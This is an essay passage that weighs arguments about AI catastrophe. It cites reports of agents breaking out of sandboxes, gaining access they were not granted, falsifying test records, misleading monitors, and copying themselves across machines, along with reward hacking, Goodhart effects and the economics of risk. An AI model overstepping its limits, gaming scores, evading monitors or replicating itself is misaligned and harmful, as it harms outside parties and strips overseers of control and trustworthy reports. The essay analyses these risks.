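Such behaviour can occur without a fault in the set-up. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

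Anthropic also simulated these situations. In one simulation, the model faced a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted area. In another, it had a coding task it could not finish without leaving its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% of runs | 56% of runs |
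| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the comparison, did much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise. But the older Opus 4.6 committed fewer severely harmful acts than either, so the exercise does not show steady progress. Anthropic cautions against ranking the models finely or taking the rates at face value, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the model correctly wrote that some part of the situation was fake. The blackmail experiment suggests that this does not excuse every case, because Claude Opus 4 did more harm there when it wrote that the situation was real.

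The clearest evidence about causes comes from a model that Anthropic trained to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, which is known as reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. Because researchers changed the training and observed the result, the experiment directly supports the claim that flawed rewards in training can lead to serious misbehaviour in other settings.

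### How much of the path the evidence covers

These results strongly support Carlsmith's account of how training goes wrong. They also show capable systems acquiring access and resources that nobody gave them, and companies deploying models without knowing how they would behave. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe, and the company did not discover a January 2026 break-in until August. One of its monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident. When the researchers hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, the share rose to about 50 percent, which suggests the false story about a simulation had misled the monitor too.

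The incidents are not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a May 2026 report by METR, an independent AI evaluator that had access to internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of these the agents actively tried to cover their tracks. This count cannot show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found only the same four incidents, but it cannot show this either, because most of the models in those transcripts had no internet connection to misuse.

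The rest of the path has much less support. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. The Hugging Face agents did coordinate and falsify records, but they did so to pass a test. Nobody has reported damage close to Carlsmith's trillion dollars, or a system that kept power after people tried to take it away. The repository removed Mythos 5's malicious software within an hour. On the separate question of AI that automates AI research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low.

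Carlsmith treats small failures of this kind as warning shots, which give people a chance to correct the problem before it grows. Anthropic has since built monitors that reliably block such break-ins in its tests. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack is less confident, and writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get". That could happen if later systems hid their misbehaviour better, but the agents in July were trying to deceive a scoring program and left a long written record that people could read.

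### Whether wanting some power leads to taking all of it

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that instrumental convergence shows only that some power is useful for most goals, not that an agent would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. His *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) makes a related argument against mathematical results that advocates cite in support. Those results concern what would be best for most of the goals an agent could have, but developers do not pick goals at random.

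The 2026 incidents illustrate the gap. Mythos 5 looked for money because it needed a phone number, and nothing suggests that it would have kept collecting money afterwards. Carlsmith can reply that how much power an agent seeks depends on its objective and on the downsides of acquiring that power, so a more capable system with an open-ended objective might seek far more. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on the claim that future systems will have open-ended objectives, for which there is little direct evidence.

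The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of an intelligence that slips out of control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power, arguing that a very capable system can still control nothing because people decide what to connect it to. Before a company put an AI in charge of anything important, they say, the system would have to prove itself in less important work, where one that wildly misread its instructions would fail. They expect adoption in high-stakes fields to take decades. They would also rely on limited permissions, audits, monitoring and fail-safes, which can work even if the system's aims are faulty. They consider catastrophe from misalignment a speculative risk and favor policies that make society resilient to many kinds of failure.

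The incidents partly support them. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and an ordinary safeguard in its commercial products would have blocked the three that it tested. But the agents also gained access that no one had decided to grant them, so an AI system's power is not always limited to what people choose to give it. The problem occurred even though Mythos 5 had passed its tests before release. None of those tests combined an impossible exercise with conflicting signs about whether the surroundings were real.

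### Fear of AI and fear of the future

Robin Hanson, who proposed the leverage penalty, thinks much of the alarm about AI is a general fear of change that language models have made vivid. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he assumes that human cultures are very plastic, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours even without AI. They will also be more powerful than we are, and some of us may live to come into conflict with them. Hanson adds that if people in the past had understood the changes ahead of them, they would probably have voted against most of what we now call progress.

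This is a version of the charge that the argument proves too much, and it succeeds against anyone whose only complaint is that the future will not share our values. Carlsmith makes the narrower complaint that humans should not lose power to systems that have escaped their control, which does not assume that humans should always keep power. Hanson grants that a single AI that suddenly conquered the world would be less likely than a world of many AIs to respect the property of the people left behind. He considers such a conquest implausible, but the psychology of people who fear it does not help settle that dispute about the mechanism.

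In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson recommends dealing with problems once people understand them better and can picture them concretely. He wrote that AI was not yet powerful enough to cause harm. He also thought it unlikely that owners who heavily test and monitor their profitable AIs would fail to notice a radical change in the AIs' values. The claim about harm is no longer true, because AI agents have since broken into several organisations, and by Hanson's own standard these are concrete problems to work on now. Anthropic took seven months to find one break-in, which also counts against relying on owners to notice, although that model was recklessly pursuing its assigned task and had not acquired new values.

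### Cowen's demand for a model and Alexander's reply

Tyler Cowen made two objections in the spring of 2023. In March he argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radically new technology. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he writes that Americans have little practice at this because they have seen no truly radical technological change for most of their lives. Nobody at the start of printing knew what it would bring, yet he thinks it was good that people went ahead. He added that destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future in which things hold together, so the longer people reason about AI, the more pessimistic they become.

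Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that this was a "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. As a counterexample, he imagines that astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The situation would be extremely uncertain, but nobody would conclude that it was safe.

Alexander considers three better versions of Cowen's argument and rejects them all. The first is that hardly anything has ever threatened to wipe out humanity, so the starting estimate should be very low. But that estimate depends on the comparison chosen, because humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, while by Alexander's count more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times. The second is that extinction is only one of many possible futures, but by that reasoning anyone could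 make extinction less likely by thinking up more futures. The third is that a danger has zero probability until someone proves it. Some doctors reasoned this way about whether the coronavirus could spread between people, and they were wrong.

The unknown-tail argument reverses this fallacy by inferring a need for precaution from the same ignorance. Alexander's reply defeats the inference to safety but does not establish danger, and one of his rules would prove too much. He suggests that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. That rule would justify panic over the statement that a new glue will end the world. He adds that anyone who gives a different probability is no longer relying on uncertainty alone and needs to present a specific case. Chemistry provides such a case about glue, but one about AI has to come from something like Carlsmith's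 six steps.

In May, by contrast, Cowen asked for more precise reasoning. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) says the interview covered his view that those who worry about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against an uncertain risk. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes his complaint that two decades of discussion had not produced a single model of how the world was supposed to end. Epidemics and climate change have models that critics can inspect and test against data.

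The two objections are hard to combine. One reader of the challenge pointed out that if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, a mathematical model of them would only give an appearance of knowledge. Another reader built a simple model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI becomes better at deception than people are at oversight. He reports that Cowen liked the model but agreed that it was not evidence. A third suggested Carlsmith's argument but doubted that it would satisfy Cowen.

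Cowen is right that equations would force people to state how fast each process runs, which matters a great deal when oversight and deception are both improving. But a mathematical argument may not specify a mechanism. Weitzman's theorem, for example, is fully mathematical and contains no account of how a catastrophe happens. Molina and Rowland correctly identified the mechanism of ozone loss, but the quantitative forecasts built on it still missed the ozone hole. The experiments of 2026 meet part of Cowen's demand better than a model could have in 2023, because researchers can now alter a system's training or surroundings and measure what it does.

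### Applying the mechanism test

In its weak form, the mechanism test requires only a stated path that checking has not refuted. Carlsmith's argument passes because experiments have confirmed the early part of his path, and the later part does not depend on assumptions invented to escape contrary evidence. The case for a strangelet disaster eventually did depend on such assumptions. Physicists could also point to old stars that had survived similar collisions, but no comparable evidence of safety is known for advanced AI. The gradual disempowerment argument passes more narrowly, because its critics have questioned whether the process would run to completion but have not shown that it must stop.

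The strong form, based on Shue's conditions, requires that the mechanism be well understood and that the conditions for it be accumulating. Some of those conditions clearly are accumulating, since AI agents are becoming more capable and companies are running more of them, with access to more systems. But the tendency to misbehave has risen and fallen from one model to the next, and nobody understands it well. Anthropic could find no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. For gradual disempowerment, the spread of AI is easy to observe, but the claim that governments would stop serving people they no longer needed is still theoretical.

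Whether loss of control passes the strong form therefore depends mainly on two disputed steps: that a drive to finish a task will develop into lasting power-seeking, and that people will by then be unable to correct it. Someone who thinks both are likely will see the 2026 incidents as the start of this process, while someone who expects AI systems to remain tied to their tasks will see a serious security problem with a familiar kind of remedy. Failing the strong form would not show that AI is safe, since chlorofluorocarbons would have failed it for forty years despite being harmful.

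Experiments can address the first of these disputes without anyone building a dangerous system. Anthropic reran its internal research model from the point where the target disappeared, this time with a permitted way to give up. The model used that option within four turns in every run, which counts against a general tendency to seek power in this model. If later systems did not use the same option and kept gathering access after their task had ended, the sceptics' case would be much weaker.

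## Whether harm from AI is heavy-tailed

The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did limited damage. The heavy-tail test requires evidence about the size of harms, and knowing how such break-ins happen does not show how bad the worst would be. People who call AI risk fat-tailed may mean the error in a training objective, the loss from a single incident, or the total loss when thousands of organisations depend on the same model. A heavy tail in one does not establish a heavy tail in the others. For example, an AI system can optimise a wildly mistaken score and produce only nonsense, and small losses can add up to a disaster if they happen on the same day.

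### Selecting for a flawed score

Suppose an AI system learns to maximise a proxy score that equals an answer's true value plus an independent error, and that value and error both average zero. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answers then selects for both value and error.

If value and error follow the same bell curve, each accounts on average for half of the score. An answer that scores 10 has an expected value of 5, and selecting for higher scores always helps. Suppose instead that value still follows a bell curve but error follows a power law. A score of 100 could come from a value of 50 and an error of 50, but a value 50 standard deviations above average practically never occurs, while an error of 100 is only rare. Nearly every answer with that score therefore has a huge error and an ordinary value.

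In the table, value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed error follows a Student-t distribution with a tail index of 3.

| Score | Expected value, bell-curve error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, selecting for higher scores raises expected value up to a score of about 3, after which expected value falls back toward its average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They show that expected value returns to its average whenever the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

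El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if the true value and the proxy's error both follow power laws and the value has the fatter tail, the proxy works better the harder one selects. If the error has the fatter tail, a good overall correlation gives little protection. With a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and value, their rule of thumb for power-law errors is to keep at least about the top 14 percent of candidates, while their rule for bell curves allows selection down to about the best one in 50 billion.

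To guard against such errors, developers often penalise a chatbot for departing from its original behaviour while they train it to score well on a reward model, a second AI system that has learned to predict human ratings. They usually measure the departure by KL divergence. Suppose that after training, one answer in 100,000 earns a reward above a million, which raises the average reward by at least 10. If the original chatbot's rewards have an exponential tail, this change produces a KL divergence of about 10. If they follow a power law with an index of 3, the divergence is only about 0.0003, because the original chatbot already gave such answers far more often than it would with an exponential tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can earn an enormous score while behaving almost exactly as before and being no more useful.

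### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B. They had both models score random strings of text, and had Starling also score 16,000 chatbot-written texts. The rewards for the chatbot's texts roughly followed a bell curve. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random text were heavy-tailed, but a useful chatbot wouldn't write random text. The researchers also searched for texts that Starling overrated. If a chatbot had produced the best of these 1 percent of the time, its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

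They measured the reward rather than the error, and they could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible texts. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that common open reward models were roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails artificially to test a remedy. It replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes rare, extreme departures more heavily, and this kept the proxy closer to the reward it stood for.

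However, thin tails do not guarantee that a proxy is safe. Leo Gao and colleagues had found that training against small reward models eventually makes a chatbot worse, which should not happen if errors are thin-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on value, and they give an example in which value follows a bell curve. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre answers, whose value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. To score 10 without error, an answer would have to be 10 standard deviations better than average. A mediocre answer needs an error of only about 4.5 standard deviations, so nearly all the top scores go to mediocre answers, even though value and error are both thin-tailed.

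The agents that attacked Hugging Face illustrate the same point. They cheated to get a pass mark, and because that score has an upper limit, the error in that score cannot have a heavy tail. Evidence that reward errors are thin-tailed would rule out one route to misbehaviour, but not the mechanism that Carlsmith described.

### From no gain to catastrophe

The word "catastrophic" in Kwa and colleagues' title suggests more harm than their theorems show. In the theorems, heavy-tailed error returns the system's value to its level before training, which wastes the developer's effort but leaves nobody worse off than with the original chatbot.

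Training does harm only if the errors are largest where the outcomes are worst. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error's tail gets fatter as outcomes get worse, with a tail index that falls from 4 for the best outcomes towards 3 for the worst. An error a thousand times the typical size is roughly a thousand times as common at an index of 3 as at 4, so the most extreme scores come disproportionately from terrible outcomes. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the selected outcomes falls without limit, even though the error averages zero for every outcome.

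El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the program shows. The developer's measure of satisfaction underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction, but the version that scored best on the measure achieved a satisfaction of only 986, when the best available was 56,539. This is a toy example, and they call it suggestive but not compelling. Still, it offers a plausible reason for error and harm to go together, because the program changes the tastes of the user it is meant to satisfy.

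The situation is similar when an agent can raise its score by tampering with the scorer and the tampering also does damage. We can't infer the amount of damage from the distribution of scores, because it depends on what the agent can access.

### What incident records can show

Public databases of AI incidents do not record losses in a form that can be used to estimate a tail index. Their incident counts also differ widely. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merges three databases into 1,901 incidents, while *RiskNet* (2026), which groups news reports automatically, counts 54,386. *RiskNet* does report a power law, but for the number of news reports about each incident. This does not show that losses follow a power law, because a celebrity deepfake that costs little can get more coverage than an expensive software failure, which may not be reported at all.

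Some databases rate severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses ratings from 0 to 5 for about 1,500 incidents and treats them only as a ranking. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and no incident can score above 5, so such ratings can't be used to estimate a tail index. Severe cases are also scarce. In the self-driving vehicle data in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96 percent of incidents are rated negligible or minor, and only three are rated substantial. With three observations in the tail, the standard error of an estimated tail index is more than half the estimate.

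*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that people systematically underreport harm from AI. Underreporting distorts the tail only if it varies with the size of the incident, and large incidents probably attract more attention. If the chance of an incident becoming public grows with the square root of its size, a true tail index of 2 will look like 1.5. Confidential settlements could have the opposite effect by hiding some of the largest losses, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

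Insurers mostly don't have better figures, even though they pay for losses in money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains why. As of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", ordinary policies that neither price AI risk nor exclude it. Where insurers do cover AI explicitly, they usually cap payouts in the tens of millions of dollars. An insurer with a $20 million cap pays the same for a $20 million loss as for a $2 billion one, so its payouts cannot show how far the tail extends.

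Trout, whose company insures AI, and the report's other contributors estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80 percent from 2023 to 2025. An index of incidents doubled each year, while use grew about four and a half times each year. The contributors consider these data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions. They also report that the worst losses seemed to grow. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in an AI search summary had lost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families were also bringing wrongful-death suits against AI companies.

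This is weak evidence that the tail is getting fatter. If the number of incidents quadruples, the largest one grows by a factor of about 2.5 at a tail index of 1.5, even if the distribution stays the same. The jump from one refund to tens of millions is far greater, but these cases were hand-picked, and companies had begun to use AI for more valuable work. That can raise losses without fattening the tail, since the tail index stays the same even if every loss becomes a hundred times larger. Trout and colleagues write only that losses "could become heavy-tailed".

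The best evidence for a heavy tail in losses per incident is indirect. Data breaches were already heavy-tailed, and an AI agent that breaks into organisations will find records spread among them just as unevenly, so the breaches it causes will probably be heavy-tailed too. AI passes the heavy-tail test in this area, but, as with knives, we can infer little from that about the risk of ruin.

### Tails supplied by judgement

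Without loss data, modellers have to choose the tail themselves. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from the known failures of a comparable machine, such as a warehouse robot, and adds a small probability of a loss drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose both that probability and how heavy the tail is. This is a sensible way to prepare for surprises, but citing the model as evidence of heavy tails would be circular. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) reports that there is no historical record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how strongly extreme losses occur together, and argues that the estimate has to be based on cloud outages and similar events.

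*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) places the difficulty earlier. An insurance model combines how often events happen with how much each one costs, and nobody can write down a distribution of costs without some idea of what could go wrong. The paper proposes that one group should write detailed scenarios and a separate group of underwriters should then estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers that cover terrorism already do something similar. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner and the wind direction.

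This procedure turns part of an unknown tail into a list of dangers that others can criticise, much as the mechanism test requires. It can also reduce alarm, because a vaguely feared outcome may look less likely once someone has to spell out every step. But the numbers are still judgements, and the list omits scenarios that nobody thinks of. Judgements can still be accurate when they rest on engineering. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers estimated the risk of accidents with remarkable accuracy in the 1970s despite very little data, which they attribute partly to inspectors and engineers who examined the plants.

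### Many users, one model

Suppose that 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of an AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the number of firms that fail each year is almost always close to 100. If all the firms depend on one model and fail only when it does, the average is still 100, but each year there is a 99 percent chance that no firm fails and a 1 percent chance that all of them do. The middle row of the table is closer to the actual market, where three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Its figures are calculated as if the three supplied equal shares of 80 percent and the remaining firms failed independently.

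| Dependence among 10,000 firms | Average failures a year | Chance that over 2,000 fail | Chance that over 5,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | practically zero | practically zero |
| Three shared models | 100 | 3% | 0.03% |
| One shared model | 100 | 1% | 1% |

Dependence of this kind makes a very bad year much more likely, but it does not produce a power law. The total loss cannot exceed the number of firms multiplied by the most each can lose. If each of 10,000 firms can lose at most a day's work, the worst case is 10,000 days' work. A larger total requires either larger losses at individual firms or a process that spreads the damage to firms that never used the model.

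Good evidence shows that a fault can reach many users at once. In 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update about a week later after users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Researchers discovered a flaw that exposed customer data and affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Three companies provide about 60 percent of the cloud computing behind AI agents. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which had nothing to do with AI, was caused by a single faulty software product, and Trout and colleagues estimate that it cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

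Copies of a model can also go wrong together because they reason alike. The agents that attacked Hugging Face joined forces although they had started on supposedly separate exercises. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents received the same scam message and each correctly judged it to be fake. But they confirmed each other's opinion instead of checking independently, and became overconfident in the safety of the system they were overseeing. A second agent may therefore not provide an independent opinion.

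So far, nobody has recorded a major loss from a correlated AI failure. Most application developers keep a backup from another provider, each provider runs several different models, and companies often repair flaws before anyone exploits them at scale. These protections would help less against an attack that works on every company's models, and researchers have demonstrated such attacks. The economic damage could also spread beyond the users. In a scenario from Trout and colleagues, a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage might cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers and investors then abandoned AI, though no data on AI support that figure. Their precedent is the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks, when the loss of terrorism insurance stalled construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in.

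### Heavy tails in the benefits

Ignorance about a technology applies to its benefits as well as its harms. When Weitzman averaged over the possible spreads of a bell curve, both tails of the distribution became fatter. Anyone who argues that AI might do immense harm because nobody knows its limits has to accept, for the same reason, that it might do immense good.

The economist Charles Jones asks how to weigh the two. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year of use, and each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Society chooses how long to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

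value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth rate / yearly extinction risk

The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is about 6, because Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each. This ratio rises as people grow richer, because life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, and society should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on α, the measure of risk aversion in Weitzman's utility function.

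| Risk aversion | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| α = 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| α = 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right-hand side falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all in any of the three cases. Jones says both risk figures are made up. The model is useful for showing how much the result depends on them and on α, but it can't be used to decide what to do about AI until someone supplies better numbers.

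It also shows what an unlimited benefit would be worth. At α = 2, utility in the model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Utility today is 6, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Since the model counts extinction as 0, a single gamble on infinite consumption is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below 1 in 7. At α = 3 the limit is 1 in 13. At α = 1 utility has no ceiling, so a large enough prize would justify any risk short of certainty, much as in Pascal's mugging.

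Equal ignorance about both tails therefore need not leave the choice undecided. When α is 2 or more, each gain in wealth matters less than the one before, and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size, which favours precaution. But this case for precaution depends on a judgement about how much wealth matters, and people reasonably differ on that. Jones notes that the poor should be readier than the rich to accept the gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

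The advantage shrinks if AI would also lengthen lives. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and a lower death rate directly offsets extinction risk. In Jones's calculations, a society with α = 3 would accept an extinction risk of about 25 percent if AI halved mortality. On the other hand, the better the future would be, the more extinction would destroy. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a related analysis from 2025, caps extinction risk at only 0.000001 in its model and finds that a patient planner who expects fast growth would still give up a substantial share of consumption to remove it. That result is close to Pascalian, because it depends almost entirely on the size of the future.

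Society can also spend money to reduce the risk while continuing to use AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value Americans place on their own safety, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of national output a year, without counting future generations. The argument requires a risk that is not tiny and measures that reduce it, but not a fat tail.

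## Whether AI can spread or amplify itself

A technology meets the spread test only if its harm can copy or amplify itself without further human action. A fault in one AI model that reaches thousands of firms does not meet the test if it reaches them because people there chose to use the model. People who say AI spreads may mean that users copy a model, that a running system copies itself, or that AI speeds up the development of better AI. Only the last two are relevant to the test.

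People who copy a model can stop, just as farmers could stop planting modified maize. Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those files, so a published model persists much as CFCs persist in the air, but it does nothing until someone runs it. A program that copies itself is different because, even if a criminal launches it, it then needs no human help.

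### The branching condition

A population of self-copying programs grows only if each running copy leaves, on average, more than one successor before it stops running. The same condition decided whether an escaped gene would spread among wild plants. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply it to AI. In each period, a copy's attempt to add more copies succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ copies on average, and a fraction μ of the existing copies disappears because defenders find them or their computing time runs out. A copy lasts 1/μ periods on average, so the population grows if

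κq / μ > 1

The left-hand side is the average number of successors per copy. The table assumes that each copy tries once a day to take over another machine and that each success adds one copy.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Successors if shutdown takes 3 days on average | 10 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 33% | 0.99 | 3.3 | 9.9 |

With a 5 percent success rate, the population dies out if shutdown takes 10 days but doubles about every six weeks if it takes 30. With a 33 percent success rate and shutdown in 10 days, it doubles every three days. Faster defenders can therefore stop an outbreak without making the AI less capable.

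Even if each AI copy produces more than one successor on average, a single copy's line may die out by bad luck. If copying and shutdowns happen at constant rates, the chance of this is 1 divided by the average number of successors. With an average of 1.5 successors, one line has a two-thirds chance of dying out, but the chance that ten independent lines all die out is only about 2 percent.

A copy that rented its computer would also have to pay for it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that renting a processor able to run a small but capable model costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $36 a day at the midpoint. Suppose that setting up a successor costs $250 and that hosting companies close fraudulent accounts after 10 days on average. A copy that earned $50 a day would save $14 a day, enough to fund an average of 0.56 successors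 before its account closed. The population would grow only if each copy earned more than $61 a day, or more than about $44 if accounts lasted 30 days. Copies on stolen computers would pay no rent, but somebody would have to find those computers and keep their owners from noticing.

These examples treat each copy as working alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they learned, and Crawley and Tanaka show that sharing can create a critical population size, above which a group grows. In their example, 16 cooperating agents succeed 10 percent of the time but need to succeed 20 percent of the time to replace their losses, so the group shrinks. If each doubling of the group makes failure about 2.4 percent less common, a group larger than about 463 grows, even though no single agent has become more capable.

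That threshold depends heavily on how much cooperation helps, which nobody has measured for self-copying. If doubling the group helped half as much, the threshold would be about 13,400 agents, and if it helped twice as much, the threshold would be 86. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, which is doubtful. They present theirs as a toy model and do not claim that current systems are near a threshold. But they make a good case for testing larger groups. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, while its published results for teams on cybersecurity tasks go up to only 16 agents.

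### Tests of self-copying

Early tests gave AI systems most of what they needed to replicate. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), researchers told two open-weight models to replicate themselves without further help. In ten trials each, one based on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded five times and one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded nine times. This mostly required writing code and running commands, which language models already did well. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 32 systems, of which 11 succeeded. The smallest of these used a model that fits on a personal computer. The systems had direct access to the machine where the copy would run, so the tests showed that they could install themselves but not that they could obtain a computer.

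RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divided self-replication into separate tasks: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out, installing them on a new machine, and remaining there. Air and colleagues report that in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the other tasks. The benchmark did not test whether they could complete the whole sequence, which is much harder. A system that succeeds half of the time at each of four stages completes all four in about 6 percent of attempts.

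*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated the tests by Pan's group as weak evidence that AI can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that it cannot. Neither showed an AI system replicating repeatedly while also acquiring resources and evading detection.

The study by Air and colleagues, published in May 2026 by the research group Palisade, combined the stages. An agent had to break into another computer, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy so that it answered requests. The researchers gave the agent one prompt, the target's address and ordinary software tools. Each target had a single easy flaw and none of the defences a company would normally install. It also held login details that real websites rarely store there. The success rates below exclude runs in which the model refused the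 task.

| Model | Released | Runs refused | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 56% | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of an open-weight Qwen model instead. Their runs measure skill at the task but are not literally self-copying. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, copied itself in 33 percent of the runs it did not refuse.

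In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one machine to three others in turn, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened, though the researchers had set up each machine so that the copy running there would find the next target. Later steps were less reliable in the team's tests with a larger Qwen model. Its copies succeeded in 9 percent of second steps and 6 percent of third steps. At those rates, a copy would need 11 to 17 attempts on average to produce another copy.

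In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems could not yet combine such abilities reliably, over long periods and in the real world. Air's team has since shown an agent combining them, but only briefly and against easy targets. The agent had its target's location, so the experiments did not test whether it could find computers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, which the researchers consider the likely bottleneck.

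One way round that bottleneck is to use weaker computers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic tested whether small models could run on cheap connected devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or a similar model working on 8 of 9 types of hardware. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that a larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole copying process on a network of eight simulated devices in four of five trials. Those devices required no login, and the model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because it was too large for them.

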